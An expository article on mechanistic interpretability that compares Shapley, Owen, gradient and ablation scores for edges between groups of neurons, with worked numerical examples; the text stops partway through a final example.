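# Shapley Values for Edges Between Groups of Neurons, Compared with Gradient and Ablation Scores

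## What does it mean to score an edge between two groups of neurons?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. People choose how to arrange the layers, but a training procedure sets the numbers that govern the calculation, without recording what each one is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, often draw a trained network as a graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose edges show which parts feed into which. An edge score measures how strongly the part at the start of an edge affects the part at its end.

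When each node is a group of neurons, an edge's score summarizes the effect of many neurons on many others, and different methods can give different scores. One method uses the Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who took part. The main alternatives use gradients, or remove part of the network and measure what changes.

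### Layers, neurons and channels

A neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a fixed number (the bias), and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one alone. For a target neuron $t$ with two sources $x_1$ and $x_2$:

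$$t = \text{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b)$$

The result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input, while the weights and bias stay fixed after training.

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide a small set of weights across the whole image. A unit in such a network therefore produces a grid of values, one for each position, called a channel or feature map. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) count both a single unit and a whole feature map as one neuron. This is convenient and does little harm, but it means that a connection between two neurons may be a grid of weights. For example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay on reading image networks through their connections, show two neurons joined by a five-by-five grid of positive and negative weights.

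A circuit is a part of the graph proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Olah and colleagues define its edges as the trained weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an edge more loosely, as representing a flow or transformation of information between two nodes. We can read a weight directly from the network, but we have to measure a flow of information, which is difficult.

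### Why researchers group neurons

Single neurons often have no single meaning, which is a problem for the simplest approach, making every neuron its own node. InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It picks out eyes and whiskers in some pictures and shiny bonnets in others, rather than a shape they share. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one link between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

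Conversely, the network can spread one feature, meaning a property of the input that it represents, over several neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, since the network seldom has to use the same neurons for cars and dogs at the same time.

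That explanation is popular but unproven. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis for large language models and warn that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, explains that neurons can be polysemantic without any crowding, because rotating a set of perfectly separate features is enough to make them so. For example, suppose that $f$ and $g$ are the strengths of two features, and that one neuron carries $f + g$ while another carries $f - g$. Each neuron mixes the two features, but adding their activations cancels $g$ and leaves $2f$.

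The small example also shows that a pair of neurons can hold information that neither holds alone, whatever causes the mixing. Cao and colleagues conjecture that one polysemantic neuron cannot reliably indicate whether a concept is present, so a network uses groups of neurons that share a visual feature. Grouping also makes the edges easier to inspect. Two layers of 500 neurons have 250,000 possible edges between them, but sorting each layer into 20 groups leaves 400, few enough for a person to look through.

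Grouping is still a compromise. A neuron placed in a "wheel" group because it responds to wheels may also respond to other things, and any score for the group's edges includes its effects on inputs that contain them. Many researchers therefore prefer to look for features as directions, which are weighted combinations of all the neurons in a layer and need not line up with individual neurons.

### Why the trained weight is a poor score

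The weight is the obvious candidate for an edge score because it requires no extra computation. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) notes that analyses of networks commonly assume that large weights mark important neurons.

The target receives the weight multiplied by the source's activation, so a weight of 5 on a silent source delivers nothing, while a weight of 0.2 on a source at 30 delivers 6. *Neural network relief* (2021), which deletes weak connections to make a network smaller, therefore includes activation in its score. It averages the absolute value of weight times activation over many inputs, then divides by the total of all such terms (bias included) arriving at the same target. This correction matters in practice because a language model can have large weights between features that never occur together on real text, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe in *Characterizing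 interference weights in a tiny language model*.

Averaging the products still treats the target as a plain sum, which the nonlinearity makes false. Take a target with two sources, both with weight 1, and a bias of −10:

$$t = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 10)$$

When both sources are at 6, the target's activation is 2. When one is at 6 and the other is at zero, the total is −4 and the target does not activate. Neither source at 6 can activate the target without the other, and the two weights alone don't show this dependence. *HINT* (2022), a method for finding which neurons encode a concept, uses Shapley values for much the same reason. Reading a classifier's weights as contributions assumes that the neurons are independent, which is generally untrue.

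Many interesting edges also join neurons that are not in adjacent layers, and then there is no weight to read. One remedy is to multiply the weights along each route from source to target and add up the routes, ignoring the nonlinearities on the way. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, call the results expanded weights. They find them useful but give a case in which they mislead. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect the boundaries of objects by looking for fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, in either order. A stripped-down version has two neurons in the middle layer and adds them together:

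$$t = \text{ReLU}(x - y) + \text{ReLU}(y - x)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right. The source $x$ reaches the target by two routes, one with weight +1 and one with weight −1, so its expanded weight is zero. The same is true of $y$. Yet with $x = 8$ and $y = 0$ the target's activation is 8. The expanded weight adds the two routes together, although the ReLUs never let both operate at once.

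An edge between groups is even harder to score because it contains many weights. Three source channels and four target channels have twelve grids of weights between them, or 300 weights if each grid is five by five. Summing the weights lets excitation and inhibition cancel, while summing their absolute values counts connections that never carry a signal.

### The vocabulary of attribution

One can score an edge by how much of some result it produced, rather than by how large the connection is. Attribution means dividing a result, or a change in it, among the parts that produced it. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines attribution for a network's inputs as a list of each input's contribution to the prediction. The same definition works when the parts are neurons, groups or edges.

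A part's contribution is defined only relative to what would have happened without it. Every neuron in a sum must have some value, so the analyst chooses a baseline value to represent its absence. The baseline is usually zero, but it can also be the neuron's average activation or its activation on some other input. The choice affects the score. In the example with the bias of −10 and both sources at 6, lowering $x_1$ to zero reduces the target from 2 to 0. If the baseline is instead the average of $x_1$ over the data, and that average is 5, the target falls from 2 to 1.

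Ablation means lowering a part to its baseline and recording how the result changes. When the replacement value comes from a run of the network on another input, researchers usually call this patching. A gradient is the rate at which the result changes as the part's activation changes by a tiny amount, without removing the part. For $x_1$ in the same example, the gradient is 1, so raising $x_1$ from 6 to 6.01 raises the target from 2 to 2.01.

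Other terms come from cooperative game theory, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) reviews for readers outside economics. The parts are the players. A coalition is a set of parts left at their actual values while the others are set to the baseline, and the payoff is the quantity to divide. In the example, the payoff is the target's activation and the baseline is zero. There are four coalitions, including the empty one. The empty coalition and each source alone have a payoff of 0, and the two sources together have a payoff of 2.

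Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the scores to add up to the payoff with every part present minus the payoff with none. Game theory usually defines the payoff with no parts as zero, but a neuron with a positive bias fires even when all its sources are off, and no source should get credit for that. In the example, complete scores must add up to 2, but the ablation scores add up to 4 because removing either source lowers the payoff by 2.

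Completeness matters for saying what share of a target's activation a group supplied, such as 40 per cent, because the scores must then add up to the whole. It doesn't matter for predicting the effect of removing the group, which the ablation score gives even if the scores of different groups overlap.

### Influence on the target and influence on the output

An edge score can measure one of two things, depending on the choice of payoff. The first is how much the source group changes the activation of the target group. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) takes this approach for single neurons, dividing a neuron's output among its inputs. The second is how much the output of the whole network depends on the link between source and target. The payoff is then based on the network's output, such as its accuracy or a logit, which is the raw score the network gives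 to one possible answer.

A source $s$, a target $t$, another neuron $u$ and an output $y$ are enough to separate them:

$$t = 3s$$
$$y = 2u + 0 \cdot t$$

When $s$ is 4, the target's activation is 12, and all of it comes from $s$. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is therefore about as strong as it can be under the first question. Its score under the second is zero, because changes in $t$ cannot affect the output. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) accounts for this in its measure of hidden units by including the weights on every path from the unit to the output, so a path of weight zero contributes nothing.

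Real networks seldom contain an exact zero, but they contain similar cases. Turner, Wu and Batson trained a very small language model and looked at the direct connections from the text fragment "IN" to the fragments that might come next. The connection to "utions" has the largest weight, even though "INutions" never occurs in the training text. This connection raises the logit for "utions", but other parts of the model lower it, and the final probabilities barely change.

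An edge can also be weak by the first measure and important by the second. Let $t = 10 + 0.1s$ and $y = 100t$. When $s = 4$, the source accounts for only 0.4 of the target's 10.4, but that 0.4 adds 40 to the output. If switching off an edge leaves the target exactly the same, nothing downstream can change through that edge either, but this is the only firm connection between the two questions.

A score for a neuron's effect on the output differs from a score for one of its edges. Suppose $t = 3s$, $u = 2s$ and $y = t + u$, with $s = 4$, so $y = 20$. Setting $s$ to zero removes all 20. Cutting only the edge from $s$ to $t$, so that $t$ receives zero while $u$ still receives 4, removes 12. Much of the published work with Shapley values scores whole neurons, so its results bear on edges only indirectly. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses a measure of the entire network as the payoff,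 and *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) uses the output of all the layers that follow.

Whether to measure an edge's influence on its target or on the network's output depends on the purpose. Influence on the target helps explain how a network assembles a dog's head from snout, fur and ears, whether or not the dog's head decides the final answer. To find out which connections a particular decision depends on, one needs to measure influence on the output. It is a mistake to compute one and test it as if it were the other, because a drop in accuracy after cutting an edge is weak evidence of whether a score correctly measures that edge's effect on its target.

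### Three families of scores

All three families of methods can use either payoff. Shapley scores average the change in the payoff from adding a part, over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Gradient scores start from the payoff's rate of change, either at the actual activations or averaged along a path from the baseline, and usually multiply it by the distance from the baseline. Ablation scores measure the change in the payoff from setting one part to its baseline and leaving everything else unchanged.

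If the payoff is a weighted sum and the baseline is the same, all three methods score each source as its weight times its distance from its baseline. The ReLU makes their scores differ. For the target with the bias of −10, ablation gives each source a score of 2, and the gradient at the actual activations times the distance from zero gives each a score of 6, although the total activation to be explained is only 2.

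## How does the Shapley value assign credit to neurons and to groups?

For the target $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 10)$ with both sources at 6, the Shapley value gives each source a score of 1, so the scores add up to the target's activation of 2. The calculation sets both sources to zero and then restores them one at a time, in each possible order. Restoring $x_1$ first leaves the target at 0, and then restoring $x_2$ raises it to 2. In the opposite order, restoring $x_2$ leaves the target at 0, and then restoring $x_1$ raises it to 2. Each source adds 0 in one order and 2 in the other, for an average of 1.

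### The formula and a worked example

Let $N$ be the set of all parts, $n$ their number, and $v(S)$ the payoff of a coalition $S$. When part $i$ joins $S$, the payoff changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$. The Shapley value is the average of the marginal contributions over all $n!$ orders in which one could add the parts:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

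Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Many orders put the same set of parts before $i$. The members of $S$ can come first in $|S|!$ different sequences, and the parts that follow $i$ can do so in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ sequences. Collecting the equal terms gives a sum over subsets instead of orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p(S)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad p(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}$$

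The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and $p(S)$ is the share of the orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

The Shapley value gives each coalition size, from 0 to $n-1$, a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With eight parts, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/8, while each of the 35 coalitions of three other parts has a weight of 1/280. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such rules for explaining AI systems, contrasts this with the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight (1/128 here).

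As an example, take a target with three sources, all with an activation of 1 and a baseline of 0:

$$t = \text{ReLU}(3a + b + c - 1)$$

The payoff is the target's activation. There are eight coalitions.

| Sources at their actual values | Total before the ReLU | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| a, b | 3 | 3 |
| a, c | 3 | 3 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 |
| a, b, c | 4 | 4 |

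The six orders then give these marginal contributions:

| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, a, c | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The subset formula gives the same result. For $a$, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for $\{b\}$, 1/6 for $\{c\}$ and 1/3 for $\{b, c\}$:

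$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(3) = \tfrac{8}{3}$$

The three scores add up to 4, the target's activation. The Banzhaf values are 2.75, 0.75 and 0.75, which add up to 4.25.

In the table of orders, a source adds its full weight (3 for $a$, 1 for $b$ or $c$) unless it comes first, when the bias reduces its contribution by 1. Each source comes first in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is its weight minus a third. This splits the bias equally among the three sources. Splitting it in proportion to the weights would give 2.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which also add up to 4, so completeness alone does not determine the Shapley value.

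### The axioms

Rozemberczki and colleagues state the theorem that does single it out. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the whole change in the payoff.
- Null player: a part that never changes the payoff, whichever coalition it joins, gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: two parts get the same score if swapping one for the other never changes the payoff of a coalition, as with $b$ and $c$ in the example.
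- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two other payoffs, each part's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Shapley himself used three axioms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the first combined completeness with the null player condition. It requires that if only the parts in some set $T$ can affect the payoff, their scores add up to the payoff of $T$.

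Completeness holds because the contributions within any single order add up to the full change from no parts to all of them, even when some are negative. A neuron that sometimes lowers accuracy when added gets some negative contributions, and these count toward the sum like any others. Adamczewski and Park (2019), in *Neuron ranking*, a study of which neurons an image network can do without, mistakenly worry that completeness may fail because of such neurons.

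The proof that no other rule satisfies the axioms, which *Neuron Shapley* reproduces for networks, breaks the payoff into very simple pieces. Let $w_R$ be a payoff that equals 1 if every part in the set $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. The null player condition gives nothing to parts outside $R$, symmetry gives the same score to every part inside it, and completeness makes those scores add up to 1. Each member of $R$ must therefore get $1/|R|$. Any payoff at all is a weighted sum of such pieces (plus a constant if the empty coalition's payoff is not zero). In the example:

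$$v = 2w_{a} + w_{ab} + w_{ac} + w_{bc} - w_{abc}$$

The source $a$ produces 2 by itself. The pair $a$ and $b$ produces 3, which is 1 more than the two produce separately, and the other pairs also produce 1 extra. These terms add up to 5 when all three sources are present, but the payoff is 4, so the term for all three together has a weight of −1. Additivity then uniquely determines the score of $a$ as $2 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{8}{3}$.

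Additivity is the property relied on most here, and it is also the least obvious of the four as a requirement of fairness. *Neuron Shapley* defends it with a practical example. Several hospitals use the same model but cannot share their patients' data, so each computes the neurons' scores on its own patients, and adding up the results gives the scores for the combined task. For edges, additivity means that a score for the average activation over a thousand images is the average of the thousand separate scores. Additivity also makes targets easy to group, though grouping sources is harder. If the payoff is the sum of the activations in a target group, a source's score for the group is the sum of its scores for the group's neurons. This would not work if the payoff were, for example, the largest activation in the group.

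### Merging sources into one player

One way to score a source group is to compute a Shapley value for each neuron and add the members' values. Another is to treat the group as one player, so that its members are always present or absent together. *Why Groups Matter* (2024), which studies attribution to groups of inputs, defines this second score as an ordinary Shapley value in a smaller game. A coalition in that game is a set of groups, and its payoff is the original game's payoff when all members of those groups are present.

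Suppose that $b$ and $c$ form a group. Four coalitions remain, with payoffs of 0 for none, 2 for $a$, 1 for $\{b, c\}$ and 4 for all. The source $a$ adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 2.5. The group adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its score is 1.5. Scoring the three sources separately and then adding the scores of $b$ and $c$ gives 2.67 for $a$ and 1.33 for the group. Both pairs of scores add up to 4, but the group's share of the target is 37.5 per cent when it is scored as a unit and 33.3 per cent when its members' scores are added.

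The scores differ because merging $b$ and $c$ removes the orders that split them, $b, a, c$ and $c, a, b$. In both of those orders, $a$ adds 3. It adds 2 in half of the four orders that remain. When $b$ and $c$ are separate, $a$ comes first in a third of the orders, so its score loses a third of the bias. Merging them raises both fractions to a half.

The breakdown into simple pieces shows more generally when the two methods agree. The piece $w_{ab}$ is split equally between $a$ and either $b$ or the group containing $b$, and all of $w_{bc}$ goes to $b$ and $c$ whether or not they are grouped. Only the piece that involves all three sources changes, since three players divide it into thirds and two players into halves. The two methods therefore always agree when the payoff has no pieces that involve three or more sources, as when a target is a sum of products of two activations. A ReLU with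 many sources usually produces pieces of many sizes, so we should expect some disagreement in a real network.

Treating the group as one player seems better suited to a graph whose nodes are groups, because it requires no states in which only part of a node is missing. However, a group of one neuron and a group of fifty each count as one player, and each group's score depends on how the researcher groups the other neurons. Merging $b$ and $c$ lowered the score of $a$ from 2.67 to 2.5, although nothing about $a$ or its connection to the target had changed. A researcher who regroups the neurons and finds a weaker edge therefore cannot conclude that the new group has less effect.

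### The Owen value

After scoring the groups as single players, a researcher may still want to know which members of a group matter. The ordinary Shapley values of $b$ and $c$ can't be used to divide the group's 1.5, because they add up to 1.33. In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen published a solution that averages only over the orders in which each group's members are adjacent.

He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give the formula. Suppose that there are $m$ groups and that part $i$ belongs to a group $B$ with $k$ members:

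$$Ow_i = \sum_{R} \sum_{S \subseteq B \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!} \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!} \left[ v(Q_R \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup S) \right]$$

$R$ runs over all selections of the other groups, and $Q_R$ contains every member of the groups selected. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for adding group $B$ to those groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for adding $i$ to the members of its own group. A coalition can therefore contain part of $B$, but it must contain all or none of any other group.

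In the example, the orders that keep $b$ and $c$ together are $a,b,c$; $a,c,b$; $b,c,a$; and $c,b,a$. In these orders, $b$ adds 1, 1, 0 and 1, so its Owen value is 0.75. $c$ also has an Owen value of 0.75. Together they get 1.5, which equals the group's score, and $a$ gets 2.5 as before.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses an equivalent two-step definition that explains this agreement. The first step finds the group's Shapley value with each subset of its members available, and the second divides the full group's value among the members by the Shapley rule. If $c$ is off, $b$ gets 0.5 in the game with $a$. If only $c$ is available, $c$ also gets 0.5, and the two together get 1.5. So $b$ adds 0.5 if it joins the group first and 1 if it joins second, which again averages 0.75. The members' scores must add up to the group's Shapley value because the second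 step divides up that value.

Owen's rule keeps completeness, additivity and the null player condition but weakens symmetry. As He and colleagues explain, it treats interchangeable members of the same group equally, and likewise interchangeable groups, but it may give different scores to interchangeable neurons in different groups. For example, if the weight of $a$ is reduced from 3 to 1, the target becomes $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 1)$. The three neurons are now interchangeable, and each has a Shapley value of 2/3. If $b$ and $c$ still form a group, the Owen values are 0.5 for $a$ and 0.75 each for $b$ and $c$. The score of $a$ is lower only because it has no group-mates. Owen values are therefore good for comparing neurons within a group, but they can mislead when used to compare neurons from different groups.

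*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) points out that the Owen value equals the Shapley value when every group has just one member. It also describes a version based on the Banzhaf value, which lacks completeness. Groups can also be nested inside larger groups. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) does this for images, with pixels inside small regions and small regions inside larger ones. The arithmetic would be the same for neurons within groups.

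### What a pair of sources adds jointly

No division of credit among single players, grouped or not, records whether two sources needed each other. At the start of this section, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each got a score of 1 because neither could activate the target alone. They would get the same scores if each added 1 to the target independently. An interaction index scores the joint effect instead. For parts $i$ and $j$ joining a coalition $S$, the joint effect is:

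$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

This is 2 for the pair that needed each other and 0 for the independent pair.

With more than two sources, the index has to average the joint effect over coalitions. The Shapley interaction index is the most direct extension of the Shapley value. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives one of its axioms, by which the interaction between two parts is the score of one when the other is always present minus its score when the other is always absent. In the three-source example, $a$ scores 3 when $b$ is always present and 2.5 when $b$ is always absent, so their interaction is 0.5. The other two pairs also have an interaction of 0.5.

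*Faith-Shap* (2022) notes that the index loses completeness once it includes pairs, so these pair scores cannot simply go on the graph beside the ordinary Shapley values. In the example, the single scores already add up to the whole activation of 4, and the pair scores add another 1.5. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes a version that keeps completeness. For singles and pairs, it gives each source only what it adds alone, which is 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ and $c$. It then measures each pair's joint effect in every order, with only the sources ahead of both present, and averages the results. For $a$ and $b$, the joint effect is 0 in the third of orders that start with $c$ and 1 in the rest, so the pair gets 2/3. The three pairs together get 2, which brings the total to 4.

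Pair scores provide information that single-edge scores don't. But they are hard to draw, because twenty source groups make 190 pairs for every target and each pair score belongs to two edges.

### Choosing the players and the payoff

This arithmetic is the same whatever the parts are. To apply it to a network, a researcher has to choose which neurons are players, what replaces an absent neuron, and which quantity to divide among the players.

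*Neuron Shapley* treats every filter in every layer of a convolutional network as a player. (A filter is the set of weights behind one channel, or neuron.) Inception-v3, an image classifier, has 17,216 filters before its final layer. To remove a filter, the method fixes its output at the mean over a set of validation images. This blocks the filter's information about a particular image but preserves the average signal to the next layer, whereas setting the output to zero would change that average. The method leaves the network's weights unchanged because retraining for every coalition would take far too much computation.

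The payoff can be any number measured by running the altered network. *Neuron Shapley* uses overall accuracy, the share of images of one class that the network recognizes, and accuracy on a set of faces with equal numbers of black and white men and women. For the last payoff, the filters of interest have the most negative scores, because they lower accuracy on the balanced set. Another payoff is the success rate of an attack that alters images to fool the network, minus the accuracy on unaltered images. Changing the payoff can change the scores a lot. For example, the ranking of filters for the attack has a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking for accuracy.

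A filter that is present in this game may not have the activation it has in the full network, because it computes its output from earlier filters, some of which may be set to their means. Removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin its accuracy. In most orders, therefore, nearly all the gain comes from the last tenth of filters to join, and a filter's score mainly reflects its effect on a nearly complete network.

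The scores in *Neuron Shapley* add up to the performance of the full network minus its performance with every filter fixed at its mean, although the paper describes them as adding up to the full network's performance. The subtracted amount is not zero, because a network with all its filters fixed gives the same answer for every image, and that answer is sometimes right. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it is right for about one image in a thousand, which is negligible. But the study also uses a network that labels faces as male or female with 98 per cent accuracy, on a test set whose classes are split 40 to 60. A constant answer is right 40 or 60 per cent of the time on that set, so the filters' scores add up to only 58 or 38 percentage points.

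Adamczewski and Park use a separate game for each layer. The players are the neurons in that layer, the payoff is accuracy on validation images, and the other layers respond as usual. *Neuron Shapley* objects to one-layer scores because they leave out interactions with neurons in other layers. The objection is fair if the goal is to find the most important neurons in the whole network, but putting all layers into one game makes the scores depend on how many steps the signal passes through. Suppose $s = 10$, $t$ copies $s$, and the output copies $t$. With baselines of zero, the output is 10 only if both neurons are present, so each gets 5. Inserting another neuron that copies the signal reduces each score to 3.33. In one-layer games, each neuron gets 10 however long the chain is.

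The one-layer game seems the better choice for an edge because the aim is to find how much of the target's activation comes from each source in an earlier layer. A neuron that only passes on a source's signal should not receive any of that source's credit.

### A concept as the payoff

The payoff can also come from outside the network. *HINT* uses the output of a small classifier trained to detect a concept such as "mammal" from one layer's activations. The concepts come from WordNet, a database of word meanings, so the method can look for "mammal" in a network whose training labels included only narrower classes such as "Husky".

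The first step is to find the positions in the layer's feature maps that matter most for the concept, using gradients. A linear classifier then learns to tell the activations at those positions from the activations for other concepts and for the background. The neurons of the layer are the players. To find the contribution of a neuron $d$, the method draws random subsets $S$ of the other neurons, gives random values to the neurons that are absent, retrains the classifier, and compares its output with and without $d$. Where $r$ is the set of activations at one position, $K$ is the number of positions and $M$ is the number of subsets drawn, the score is:

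$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{r} \left| \frac{1}{M} \sum_{S} \left( L^{S \cup \{d\}}(r) - L^{S}(r) \right) \right|$$

Because of the absolute value, this score is not a Shapley value. A neuron that raises the classifier's output by 0.3 at half the positions and lowers it by 0.3 at the others gets a score of 0.3, but it would get 0 if the signs were kept. Ignoring the signs may be useful for finding neurons that help to recognize a concept. For example, neuron 199 in one layer of the network VGG19 has high scores for both "bird" and "car", and it activates at the heads of birds but deactivates at the wheels of cars. However, *HINT* claims in its supplement that these scores satisfy completeness, which in general fails once negative contributions count as positive. The formula also does not specify how often to draw subsets of each size. If every subset were equally likely, even the signed average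 would be a Banzhaf value rather than a Shapley value.

The scores pick out informative neurons. To test them, *HINT* trains a new classifier on only the highest-scoring neurons and uses it to locate birds in photographs. With a tenth of the neurons in one layer of ResNet50, another image classifier, the new classifier locates the bird correctly in 60.2 per cent of images, compared with 4.7 per cent for a random tenth. The gap is smaller in VGG16 (66.6 against 56.2 per cent). It also shrinks in ResNet50, to 80.2 against 76.5 per cent, when the new classifier uses four fifths of the neurons. Choosing 20 neurons by these scores also works better than choosing them by the size of the classifier's weights.

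Still, a neuron can carry information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Because the classifier is added to the network, a high score for "mammal" doesn't show whether later layers use that neuron to recognize mammals. The scores also mean little when the classifier is bad. In an early layer of VGG19, the "mammal" classifier has an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1) of only 0.04, so there is almost no detection to credit to the neurons. In a much later layer, the F1 score is about 0.8.

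*HINT* treats single neurons as the players, although a network may spread a concept over many neurons. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) instead divides the network's output among groups that each represent a concept, then divides each group's share among the image's pixels. A layer's neurons seldom form such groups naturally, so the method rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates and uses blocks of these coordinates as the groups. It then rotates the activations back, so the network's output stays the same.

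Rotating the coordinates changes how credit is assigned. In the earlier example, two neurons carry $f + g$ and $f - g$, and the target adds them together. With $f = g = 1$ and baselines of zero, the neurons' activations are 2 and 0, so the first neuron gets all the credit. If the features are the players instead, all the credit goes to $f$, which both neurons carry equally. Chormai and colleagues found that Shapley values lack the mathematical form their method needs to work with rotated coordinates. They instead compute Shapley values for the original activations, or for groups of them, and then use a different rule to divide each activation's score among the concepts in proportion to what each concept supplied.

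## How can a Shapley value measure the connection between two layers?

Scoring the connection between two layers with a Shapley value starts with choosing the players. They can be the sources in the earlier layer, with the activation of a target in the later layer as the payoff. Each source's share of the activation is then the score of its edge to that target. Alternatively, the players can be the edges, with the output of the whole network as the payoff. The choice matters most when a source feeds several targets, because removing the source then removes all of its edges at once.

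### Sources as players

Let $v_t(S)$ be the activation of the target $t$ when the sources in $S$ keep their actual activations and the other sources are set to their baseline values. Any layers between the sources and the target run as usual, so the definition also works when no single weight connects a source to the target. The score of the edge from source $i$ to $t$ is the Shapley value $\phi_i(v_t)$.

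*Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* gives an example with three sources and one ReLU target. The sources have activations of −1, 2 and −1, weights of 1, 2 and 3, and baselines of zero, and the target has a bias of −1. The weighted inputs are −1, 4 and −3, which sum to −1 with the bias, so the target outputs 0. Only two coalitions activate the target, $x_2$ alone with an output of 3 and $x_1$ with $x_2$ with an output of 2. The table compares the Shapley scores with the scores from ablation and from the gradient at the actual activations.

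| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −0.17 | 1.33 | −1.17 | 0 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Gradient times distance from baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is zero because a tiny change in any source leaves the target inactive. Ablation detects that $x_3$ suppresses the target but misses that $x_2$ excites it. The Shapley value detects both effects. It's debatable, though, whether a graph should show strong edges into a neuron that is inactive on the given input, because these edges describe how the sources offset each other, and the neuron passes nothing to later layers.

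The same paper offers an approximation for ReLU targets that avoids running every coalition. If $c_k$ is the weight times the activation of source $k$, $b$ is the bias and $n$ is the number of sources, then:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i c_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{6}\sum_i c_i^2 + \frac{1}{12}\Big(\sum_i c_i\Big)^2$$

$$\phi_k \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + b}{\sigma}\right)\left(c_k + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

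Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When a given source joins in a random order, about half of the total signal has arrived, on average. The formula treats this partial signal as normally distributed, so the factor $\Phi$ is roughly the chance that the target is active at that point. The source then adds its own signal and an equal share of the bias. In the example, the formula gives −0.42, 1.16 and −1.05. The signs are right, but the scores add up to −0.32 instead of 0. A normal distribution describes the signal from three sources poorly, but it should fit better for a layer with hundreds of them.

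### Adding scores over a target group

Suppose that the target is a group $T$ and that the payoff is the sum of its members' activations, $V(S) = \sum_{t \in T} v_t(S)$. Writing $p(S)$ for the Shapley weight of a coalition, the score of source $i$ is:

$$\phi_i(V) = \sum_{S} p(S)\sum_{t \in T}\left[v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)\right] = \sum_{t \in T}\phi_i(v_t)$$

The second step swaps the order of the two sums, which is possible because $p(S)$ does not depend on the target. A source's score for the group is therefore exactly the sum of its scores for the members. The proof also works for a weighted sum of activations, so a researcher can weight some members more than others.

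For example, take two sources at 6 and two targets:

$$t_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 10), \qquad t_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

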